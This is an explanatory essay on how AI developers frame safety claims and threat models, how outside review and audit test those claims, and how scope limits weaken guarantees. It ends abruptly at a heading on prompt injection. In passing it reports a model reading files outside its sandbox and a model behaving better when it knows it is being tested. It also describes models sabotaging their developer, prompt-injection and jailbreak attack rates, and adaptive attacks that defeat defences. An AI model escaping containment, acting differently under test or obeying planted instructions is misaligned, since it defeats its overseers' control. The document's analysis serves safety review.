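# Developers' own threat models and independent review in AI safety claims

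## Safety claims, the documents that carry them and the kinds of review

AI developers publish documents about the safety of their products. Some fit on one page and are stored with a program's source code, while others are longer than two hundred pages and are released with a new model. In all of them the developer makes safety claims, which are statements that a given system has some safety property against given threats and under given conditions. Each claim rests on a threat model, in which the developer states what it wants to protect and from whom, what abilities it assumes they have, and what else it assumes. The term comes from computer security, where the threat is usually a person. In AI, the threat can also be an accident or the model itself.

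Most people who depend on developers' safety claims cannot test them. A deployer, such as a bank or hospital that uses another company's AI system, sees the product and the published documents but not the training process or the internal test results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more would only partly help, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. They want outside experts to review the confidential material and report on it. Whether that works depends on exactly what the developer claimed and who the reviewers are.

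### The five parts of a claim

A complete safety claim has five parts: the system, the property the developer says it has, the adversary or failure the developer considered, the assumptions, and the evidence. If one is missing, a reader cannot tell what would refute the claim.

For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, makes a short claim about prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read during a task, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey it. The *System Card* claims that no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of 110 browser scenarios when a feature called auto mode was on. Auto mode combines probes, which inspect incoming content for planted instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

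| Part | In this claim |
| --- | --- |
| System | Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Cowork product, with auto mode on; older models answer some requests in its place |
| Property | The agent does not carry out instructions that an attacker has planted |
| Adversary | Professional red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), with attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and ten attempts per scenario |
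| Assumptions | Real attackers do not tune their attacks to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards; the 110 scenarios resemble what users meet; users leave auto mode on |
| Evidence | No successes in 1,100 attempts, as judged by a checking program in each environment |

Anthropic states most of this explicitly, but readers have to partly infer the assumptions. The claim is well specified by the field's standards, so it is a good example for showing how much each part matters.

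With the safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, across 10 scenarios. In 21 of those 29, the session had already switched to an older model, which happens when a classifier flags a request as touching on cybersecurity or biology. In a separate test on coding tasks, an older model answered 95% of the requests nominally sent to Fable 5.1. The name in the results table therefore refers to a system of several models, and the coding figure mostly measures the older one.

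The choice of attacker affects the result even more. For the coding test, the security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker, trained it on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. With the probes on, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and got through at least once in 18 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 12.80% of attempts and got through in 36 of the same 40 scenarios, although the model had not been weakened. The browser result would not necessarily change in the same way, because browsing is a different task and the coding test did not use the whole of auto mode. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically well placed, since it practises on the test scenarios and gets many tries. That may well be right, and the company reports the bad numbers and plans to make this attacker its main coding benchmark, but the developer is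 still the one judging which attacker is realistic.

A result of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because an event that never occurs in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, so the cautious choice for *n* is the number of scenarios, 110, which gives an upper limit of about 2.7% of scenarios. This limit applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test.

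Claims about a model's behaviour usually also rest on the assumption that the model acts in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make this assumption false, because the model may then behave better than it does in use.

### Four kinds of document

The shortest document is the security note. The maintainers of a software tool write it and keep it with the code, often in a file called SECURITY.md. They explain what the tool protects against, what it does not, and usually how to report a flaw. Programmers read it before installing the tool, and security researchers read it to learn whether what they have found counts as a bug. Much of a security note is a scope statement, a passage listing the threats, systems or uses that the author's claims cover and those they exclude. The longer documents have scope statements too, but they are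 often hard to find.

Developers publish a system card with a model to report their tests of it, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Its audience includes deployers, researchers, regulators and journalists. The claims range from narrow ones, like the browser result, to very broad ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, introduces safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. That sentence specifies a system and a property, but readers have to look elsewhere for the adversary, the assumptions, the evidence and the meaning of "sufficiently".

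A risk report is a developer's estimate of how much risk its models and practices pose together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first the company issued under its current safety policy. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those the company runs only internally, and weighs their abilities against security controls and other protections. It then rates the risk in four categories of catastrophe. For example, it rates the risk of sabotage by an AI model as "very low but not negligible" and the risk of help with novel chemical or biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic planned to issue a new report every three to six months and to publish updates in system cards between reports. By September, it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) from very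 low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The public version of a risk report is redacted, but an internal team and some outside reviewers could read the redacted material in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The author starts from a top-level claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. Industries such as nuclear power and railways used safety cases long before AI developers did. In those industries, the operator typically writes the case, and a regulator reads it and can refuse permission. AI safety cases often have no reader with that power.

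In practice, the distinction between risk reports and safety cases is not always clear. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. This is very nearly a safety case, except that the company concludes with a level of risk instead of stating outright that the system is safe enough.

These documents draw on two older proposals. One is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that developers, prospective users and policymakers could compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as accuracy. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the cards as a page or two long. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) goes through their nine sections, which include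 the model's basic details, its training data, its evaluation data and ethical considerations. None of the sections was a threat model. The two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. Mitchell and colleagues also recognized that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, as *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* notes, and this problem remains.

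In the other proposal, from 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described how a developer might write a safety case for an advanced AI system. They sorted the possible arguments into four families. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Developers' reports in 2026 rely on the first three in varying combinations.

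### Who does the reviewing

Colleagues of a claim's author can review it. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team, for example, reviewed the pilot sabotage report that Anthropic (2025) published on its models of that summer. Colleagues can see nearly everything and need no contract, but they share an employer with the author, and probably many assumptions. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, which is closest to this kind of review. None of this is independent review, which means examination of a claim by people outside the organisation that made it.

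More often in AI, the developer picks an outsider. The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed the same pilot report, and METR (2026) later examined one section of the February risk report. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of them decline, and no payment depends on the results. The developer still writes the terms, which often include a redaction right that lets it remove information from the reviewer's report before publication. OpenAI goes further and requires its written approval before assessors publish.

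Review is most independent when someone other than the developer appoints the reviewer. In AI, the closest arrangement is pre-release testing by government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A developer cannot replace a government institute with a friendlier reviewer, but an institute without legal powers still needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

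External review seems to matter. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house, but acknowledges that external evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal tests did not. In one, a model read files outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it.

An audit is an independent review that uses non-public information to check claims or practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation). They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust from the company. Much outside testing is not auditing in this sense. For example, when Gray Swan attacks a model and reports a success rate, it measures something useful but does not check the developer against a standard.

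### Checking the work or testing the system

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside assessments by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, so it describes outside review from the perspective of the companies under review.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. A reviewer can rerun the developer's tests, examine whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, or trace the reasoning from results to conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum calls this last exercise holistic review, which includes analysis of safety cases. These methods catch different mistakes. Someone who reads a test's design may notice that a quiz on pathogens measures general microbiology rather than the ability to build a weapon, but will miss an error in the code. For example,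 nobody could have found by reading the method that, in earlier rounds, runs Gray Swan labelled "without thinking" had used the models' step-by-step reasoning because a default setting had changed.

In a robustness assessment, the reviewer chooses its own methods and tests the system afresh. This includes adversarial testing, in which the reviewer tries to break the safeguards as an attacker would. In supplementation, the developer brings in people with expertise it lacks, such as in virology, to help design or run its own tests. These outsiders are not checking a claim.

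OpenAI has used all three kinds of review. For robustness, outside organisations ran their own tests of GPT-5's autonomy, deceptiveness and skill at hacking. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so for confirmation OpenAI asked them to review its methods and findings instead. It changed the experiment in response to several of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. For supplementation, biology specialists worked through their own scenarios with a version of the model that refuses nothing, and scored how much it helped.

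Who picked a reviewer doesn't determine what the reviewer does. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer's own staff can do open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original work. A government institute could spend all its time rerunning a company's tests.

### Who picks the threats

Whoever makes a safety claim usually also chooses the threats against which everyone will judge it. Anthropic describes its February report as focused on its "most highly prioritized threat models". These correspond to risk categories in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic also wrote and which sets the thresholds for counting a model as dangerous. In the August report, the seventh of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic deserves credit for stating this claim explicitly, because critics can then challenge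 it. But of the eight claims, this is the one Anthropic is worst placed to judge, because its own check of the list will not include threats it never thought of.

There are decent reasons to let developers choose their own threat models. No one can test against everything, so someone has to choose, and the developer knows the system best. Some threat models, especially those for biological weapons, are also dangerous to publish in detail. But Brundage and colleagues point to two weaknesses in self-assessment. Developers have a limited ability to foresee the outside risks of what they build, and they have commercial reasons to find that it is ready for release. Even an honest developer with no commercial bias can fail to foresee those risks.

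Outside review does not necessarily reveal gaps in a developer's list of threats. A reviewer who reruns the developer's tests covers only the threats those tests were designed for. A reviewer doing a holistic review can ask whether the list is complete, and the Frontier Model Forum includes that question among the reviewer's tasks. A reviewer who designs new tests can look for threats that are not on the list, if the contract allows it. But Brundage and colleagues find that when an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its scope, its timing and what is made public.

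## How the authors of a threat model miss threats

An author can leave a threat out of a threat model without meaning to hide it. Software engineers have studied how this happens for longer than AI developers have. If the system in an experiment is small enough, experts can work out which threats the authors should find, then count how many of those the authors found.

### Six places to lose a threat

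The security engineer Adam Shostack reduced threat modelling to four questions, which Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) repeat in *Threat modeling*. Developers ask what they are building, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether they did a good enough job. They normally answer the last question themselves. The work can be divided further into about six steps, and developers can leave out threats at any of them.

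Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a small company's system in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. The system uses language models to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write a market report for each customer.

The authors start by listing assets, the things worth protecting. Here these would include the customers' records, the reports, and the company's ability to keep producing them. People tend to remember the data and forget the rest. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen asked four teams of students to write access rules for an online newspaper system. The teams mostly protected information, such as news stories, and paid much less attention to services. None wrote a rule about who may delete things.

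Next, the authors draw the system, usually as a data flow diagram showing outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The email system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties. The later steps go through the diagram element by element, so anything missing from it isn't analyzed. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), academic machine learning research has this problem on a larger scale, because researchers concentrate on securing the model, which in practice is one part of a system.

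At this stage the authors also decide what to take for granted. One student team assumed that the newspaper's storage was unlimited, so its analysis left out several denial-of-service threats. The team wrote this assumption down, so a reader could object to it. However, *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) reports that in practice authors leave such assumptions implicit.

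Developers then list the adversaries. In *It's the Psychology Stupid* (Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2014), one programmer said that developers always expect users to make mistakes but rarely think of them as evil. A developer with this habit will plan for a customer who attaches a corrupt file but overlook one who attaches a file written to take control of the language model.

For each element and adversary, the authors list possible attacks, often from a checklist. The best-known checklist is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after its six categories of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised powers). Each category comes with trees of more specific threats. To save work, authors often analyse only one of several similar elements, so they miss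 any threat specific to the elements they skipped.

The list of threats is usually too long to act on, so the authors rank it. The timing seems to matter. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study that compared people who considered risk from the start with people who ranked their threats at the end. The risk-first participants found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether each attack was feasible. The others finished early and found more medium- and low-priority threats. The two groups did not differ in productivity, so considering risk early seems to change which threats are missed.

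Finally, the authors choose tests. Even if they handled a threat correctly in all the earlier steps, they can still miss it here by testing against a weaker or less persistent attacker than the one they listed.

### How much gets lost

Scandariato and colleagues measured how many threats teams miss when they use STRIDE. In the main part of their study, 41 master's students in 10 teams analysed the newspaper system, using about 50 pages of documentation and the full catalogue of STRIDE threat trees. Two security experts had already decided which threats in the catalogue applied. The researchers computed each team's precision (the share of its reported threats that were correct) and recall (the share of the applicable threats it found).

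Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. A typical team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. The number of overlooked threats ranged from 2 to 52 across teams. In a third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system that had some security controls, and their results were slightly worse, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

The experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the catalogue the students were using, so ignorance cannot explain the low recall. The researchers looked for particular threats that everybody forgot and found none. Their impression was that the number of applicable threats had overwhelmed the teams. Recall against all real threats could be even lower, because threats outside the catalogue did not count, whether a team found or missed them.

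The students also did not seem to know how much they had missed. They rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers got the same impression from discussing the results with them at the final exams. Teams that found the attack-listing step harder tended to find more threats, while teams that spent more hours did not. This makes answers to Shostack's fourth question less reliable, because a team with a recall of 0.36 might sincerely report that it did a good enough job.

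Professionals might do better than students, although these students had more training in threat modelling than was standard at Microsoft. STRIDE clearly helped. Before using it, the third-year teams assumed that some way of checking users' identities existed, although they had instructions to deal with this, and afterwards they wrote detailed requirements for it. A structured method can therefore be well worth using even when its users miss most of the applicable threats.

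Oliveira and colleagues studied a different failure, in which people know about a threat but do not think of it. They recruited 47 participants, mostly professional developers, and told them the study was about how programmers think. Each participant worked through six short pieces of code, each with a security flaw. For the first two, the researchers asked questions that did not mention security. For the next two, they asked whether the code could produce unexpected results. For the last two, they said there was a flaw and asked where it was.

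On a scale from 0 to 2, the average scores were 0.31 without a hint, 0.90 with the question about unexpected results, and 1.10 when participants knew there was a flaw. The vague question about unexpected results therefore raised the average about three quarters as much as telling participants to look for a flaw. Practice and growing suspicion probably account for some of the improvement, because the three conditions always came in the same order. Even when told to look for a flaw, participants earned only a little over half the available marks. Twenty-five of the 47 had said they were familiar with a type of flaw that they then failed to connect with the code.

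Fourteen of the participants said that developers trust code from reputable libraries. This trust can lead developers to miss security problems. *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (2023) repeated an earlier experiment on programming interfaces, the commands through which a programmer uses other people's code, with a new group of 129 developers. It found that people reason less accurately about code when an interface has a security pitfall that is easy to overlook. Developers who write a threat model for an AI product are often in this position, because another company supplied the AI model.

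The best evidence on AI systems specifically comes from Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study of the email system. They searched the literature for threat-modelling methods that suit systems with language models, chose three, and applied each to the company's design. They then compared the results with a list of ten kinds of risk in language-model applications, compiled by security practitioners at OWASP, a software security foundation. Nine of the ten were relevant to this system.

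Two of the methods led the researchers to threats in four of the nine categories, and the other method to threats in three. They found the attacks that arrive through a model's inputs, such as prompt injection and poisoned data, along with leaks of sensitive information and attacks that run up excessive use of the model. None of the methods produced any threat in the other five categories:

- weaknesses in the supply chain, such as a compromised library or model
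- careless handling of the model's output by other software
- excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task needs
- leaks of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model
- misinformation

This result comes from one system, and the researchers counted a category as missing whenever the match was unclear. All three methods also date from 2024, when AI agents were much less capable, so newer methods may do better. But excessive agency is a serious category to miss in 2026. Its absence also fits how these methods work, since the analyst goes through a diagram asking what an outsider could do to each part and rarely considers what the model could do to everything else.

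Seven of the company's developers read the results. They valued the threats the methods did find, and one said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. The developers gave all three methods their lowest marks for threats involving people, such as users who trust a wrong answer.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet's safety case was only about a year and a half old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave wrote the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review*, which the British government published in 2009. In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

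The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Nearly everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

That record was some evidence, but much of it predated changes to the aircraft and how they were used. Engineers had added equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989, the RAF had flown the fleet harder since the late 1990s, and the airframes were getting old. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling.

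The assumption also changed what people thought their task was. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that they set out to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe, and did not look for gaps in its safety. In November 2004, while the work was under way, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

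The fatal hazard was on the list as H73, but BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified". When the company handed over its work, 40% of the hazards were open and 30% were unclassified. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". So the authors missed this threat when ranking the hazards, after somebody had already identified and recorded it.

The ministry had an outside adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, which was meant to be independent. That independence did little good, because nobody at QinetiQ examined the safety claim. QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent someone to the critical handover meeting without an adequate briefing, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately concealed how many hazards were still open, which made it easier to sign off. But anyone who had read the reports and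 asked about the unfinished entries would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

The people who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base also knew the aircraft well, but none of them had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave pointed this out in a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

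### Confirmation bias and defeaters

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the safety case format itself encourages this kind of failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she starts from confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to give it too much weight. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will naturally collect evidence of safety, and will tend to read ambiguous evidence as evidence of safety too. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis. She also complained that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work.

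Haddon-Cave agreed about the danger and called safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", but he thought them invaluable when used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would start with the risks. He also cited the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who observed that a safety case needs one person to develop it and another to attack its assumptions, and that organisations too often lack the second.

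In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make a more formal proposal that authors record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning might be wrong. For example, if a developer claims that an AI agent resists planted instructions because no attack succeeded in testing, one defeater would be that the testers had developed their attacks against an older model. The author must investigate each defeater and, if it holds up, change the system or weaken the claim. If it does not hold up, the author records the argument and evidence against it. Doubts that nobody can resolve stay in the document for readers to judge whether they are acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to continue until no plausible new information would overturn the conclusion.

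Oliveira and colleagues' result gives this proposal some indirect support, since developers found many more flaws when asked to look. But the proposal only partly answers Leveson, because authors can record only the objections that occur to them, and the STRIDE students overlooked most of the threats even with a catalogue open. The Nimrod case also shows that recording a doubt isn't enough. H73 was in effect a written defeater that nobody had answered, and three organisations went ahead anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby's method needs someone who will refuse to accept the case while serious defeaters remain open.

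### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers who publish defences for machine-learning systems nearly always attack their own defence first and report how well it withstood the attacks. Other researchers have repeated many of these tests, which gives an unusually direct measure of how reliable an author's own testing is.

An early example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner retested nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year. The defences were meant to stop adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a model to misclassify them. Athalye and his colleagues broke six completely and one partially while keeping to the threat model each paper had stated.

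Those seven defences had a common weakness. The standard attacks follow signals from the model about which changes bring it closer to an error. The defences disrupted these signals, so the developers' own attacks failed, but anyone who searched in another way could still find the errors. The developers' tests had mostly measured how well each defence disrupted the attacks used to test it.

Defences for language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, retested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The original papers on most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. In the retest, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

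The original evaluations had typically used fixed collections of known attacks, or automated attackers that did not adapt to the defence. Someone who designs a defence with known attacks in mind and then tests it on those attacks learns little about how it would fare against new ones, and real attackers can study the defence first. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power, and an attacker with fewer resources might do worse. Their success rate of above 90% is therefore not a forecast for ordinary use, though it is still a long way from near zero.

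In both retests, most of the authors had named the right threat but went wrong at the last step by choosing an attacker who did not adapt. A reader who checked only whether the threat model was complete would have found nothing wrong.

### Internal review and internal audit

A developer can address some of these failures without outsiders. Colleagues who did not write the threat model can look for missing assets, ask about unstated assumptions and write defeaters. The developer experiment suggests they will find more flaws if the company tells them that finding flaws is their job. Their main weakness is that they probably learned about the system from the people whose work they are checking. Anthropic brought in METR as well as using internal review for its pilot sabotage report, so it evidently did not consider internal review enough. Outsiders can also share the authors' blind spots, but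 they are less likely to have picked them up through discussions with the authors.

Internal audit is more formal, and is standard in banks and listed companies. The auditors work for the company but report to its board, and in principle they can see everything. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels: the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the company's decision-making. Outside evaluators mostly test models, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about the company as a whole. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for such assurance, but lets them decide how to organise it.

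An internal auditor would have been well placed to catch the Nimrod failure with simple checks, such as asking for a list of open hazards and who was closing each one, or finding out whether the adviser had read the reports. Auditors are less well placed to notice a threat that nobody has listed. In the approach Gomez and colleagues describe, auditors choose what to examine based on the organisation's risks. They are supposed to assess those risks themselves, but if they start from the developer's threat model, they may spend the whole year checking controls against the threats it already contains.

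Expertise is another limit. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to need scarce specialists and to go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid longer, which could tempt a company to do only those. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company could combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists, and show each as much confidential material as the work requires.

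Diligent auditors can also ask the wrong question. Haddon-Cave quotes Major Holden, a former railway inspector who gave evidence to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Holden complained that auditors followed paper trails and did not check what was happening in practice. He said they tested whether a railway company complied with its accepted safety case, but seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

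## How a scope statement limits a guarantee

A safety claim limits only the risk inside its scope, so a developer can find and test every threat it sets out to cover and still leave its users exposed. Threats outside the scope become no less likely, and some become more likely.

### The arithmetic of an exclusion

Suppose a company uses an AI agent that has an 18% chance of causing a serious incident within a year. Threats that the developer covers in its scope statement account for 10 percentage points of this, and threats that it excludes account for the other 8. Assume for simplicity that these are separate routes to harm and that at most one incident happens, so the chances add. The developer then improves its safeguards and cuts the in-scope risk from 10% to 1%.

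| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-scope risk | 10% | 1% |
| Excluded risk | 8% | 8% |
| Total | 18% | 9% |

The developer can truthfully announce a tenfold reduction, but the company's risk has only halved. In general, the fraction of the total risk that safeguards remove is the fraction they remove in scope, multiplied by the in-scope share of the total. Here that is 0.9 × 10/18, or one half. (If the two kinds of incident are independent and can both happen, the total falls from 17.2% to 8.9%, which is nearly the same.)

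The excluded threats made up 44% of the total risk before the improvement and make up 89% of it afterwards. The exclusions therefore matter more as the safeguards improve. Cutting the in-scope risk by another factor of ten would lower the total only to 8.1%, while cutting the excluded risk by a quarter would lower it to 7%.

The table also holds the excluded risk constant, which is reasonable for accidents but less so for attacks, because an attacker who finds one route blocked may try another. If a third of the risk that the safeguards removed comes back through excluded routes, the total is 12%.

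Readers almost never know how large the excluded risk is. From the developer's 1%, they can conclude only that the total risk is at least 1%, which is a weak guarantee.

### Windows and the Common Criteria

Buyers of ordinary software have dealt with guarantees of limited scope for decades. Since 1999 the main international standard for certifying software security has been the Common Criteria, which Microsoft's *Common Criteria Certification* describes as the replacement for several older schemes. A vendor that wants a certificate writes a Security Target, which identifies the exact product and configuration, the threats the product should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and its security functions. A laboratory then checks the product against the Security Target, so the certificate covers only what that document covers.

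Vendors can base a Security Target on a Protection Profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. In principle, this stops each vendor from choosing its own threats. But Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, says that profiles are optional, take a lot of work to write, and had been used less widely than their designers probably expected.

In 1995, Windows NT 3.5 earned a C2 rating under the older American scheme as a standalone computer with no network connection. The rating was valid for that configuration, but it didn't cover networked use, which was why many customers were buying Windows NT.

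The certificate for Windows 2000 is a better-documented case. Microsoft announced in October 2002 that the system had reached Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4), and it promoted the result heavily (Redmond Channel Partner, *Windows and Common Criteria*, 2003). The levels run from 1 to 7 and measure how strongly an evaluation supports the claim that a product meets its stated requirements, not how secure the product is. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gave the example of a program that reliably paints the screen red, which could earn EAL4 and still be useless to a customer who needs a black screen.

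Windows 2000 met the Controlled Access Protection Profile. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* quotes the profile's central assumption, a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The profile covered inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system's security. It excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people, and did not fully address malicious developers or administrators. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes a further condition that the whole network operate under the same constraints and within a single management domain, which rules out the internet.

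Shapiro turned this into advice for customers: don't connect the computer to the internet, don't run email, and don't install software unless you completely trust whoever wrote it. This is a little unfair, since a certificate that excludes the internet is not evidence either way about a product's safety there. But that left customers without evidence about the internet, where most of the trouble came from. In 2001, the year before the certificate, the Code Red worm had spread online to hundreds of thousands of Windows servers.

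Shapiro also criticised the evaluation, saying that EAL4 did not require anyone to examine the software. That may be too strong. Microsoft staff, announcing a later certificate in *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, quoted a white paper that said the laboratory's testing extended to the source code. Shapiro's point about the profile does not depend on this, because checking a product more carefully against weak requirements only makes it more certain that the product meets them.

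In fairness to Microsoft, Shapiro acknowledged that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems, and he thought commercial Unix systems were no better off. When vendors and security experts were complaining that certification was expensive paperwork, he said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that "the scheme itself is sound".

The public profile contained everything Shapiro needed for his critique, including a open statement of its assumptions. The problem arose when people repeated the grade without those assumptions. For example, the announcement of the later certificate was subtitled "here's a measure of how secure Windows Server 2003 and Windows XP are". Even readers who looked up the profile could be misled, because it described the intended environment as having a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002) called that word very unfortunate in *Windows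 2000 declared secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, and blamed a tendency to "grade inflation" among the people who wrote such documents.

### Which insiders count

AI developers also define their security standards by listing the attackers they cover. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to protect against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the standard covers activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

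On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed which employees the standard covers. It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. A sophisticated insider is defined as anyone, whatever their skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers "basic" insiders, who have neither kind of access. About a week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standards.

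On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. Its changelog gives separate reasons for the two abilities that trigger the standard. The first is the ability to help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic worries that large numbers of people might get an unguarded model, and it thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights. The second is the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Here the company worries mainly that a model might sabotage its own developer from the inside, which does not require theft.

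The first reason is plausible but incomplete, because a single thief could publish the weights, and many people would then have an unguarded model.

The second reason is harder to reconcile with the rest of the policy, which requires the ASL-3 Security Standard at the same threshold. If theft hardly matters there, it is odd to require a standard meant to prevent it. A stolen model that can do research could also speed up a less careful competitor.

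Readers cannot easily estimate the excluded risk because Anthropic does not say how many employees have the relevant access. The standard also leaves unclear how to classify a criminal group that takes over an engineer's account, since it covers criminal groups but excludes the engineer. Stolen accounts are a common way into a company.

The timing does not show that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard, though outsiders cannot rule it out. The exclusion also does not mean that these employees face no controls. In 2024 the company had described plans to require several people's approval for access to weights. It published the old scope, the new scope and its reasons, so critics can dispute the change in detail.

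The choice of attackers has since become more important. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a description of the argument a developer should make and the actors that argument should address.

### Prompt injection in agent tools

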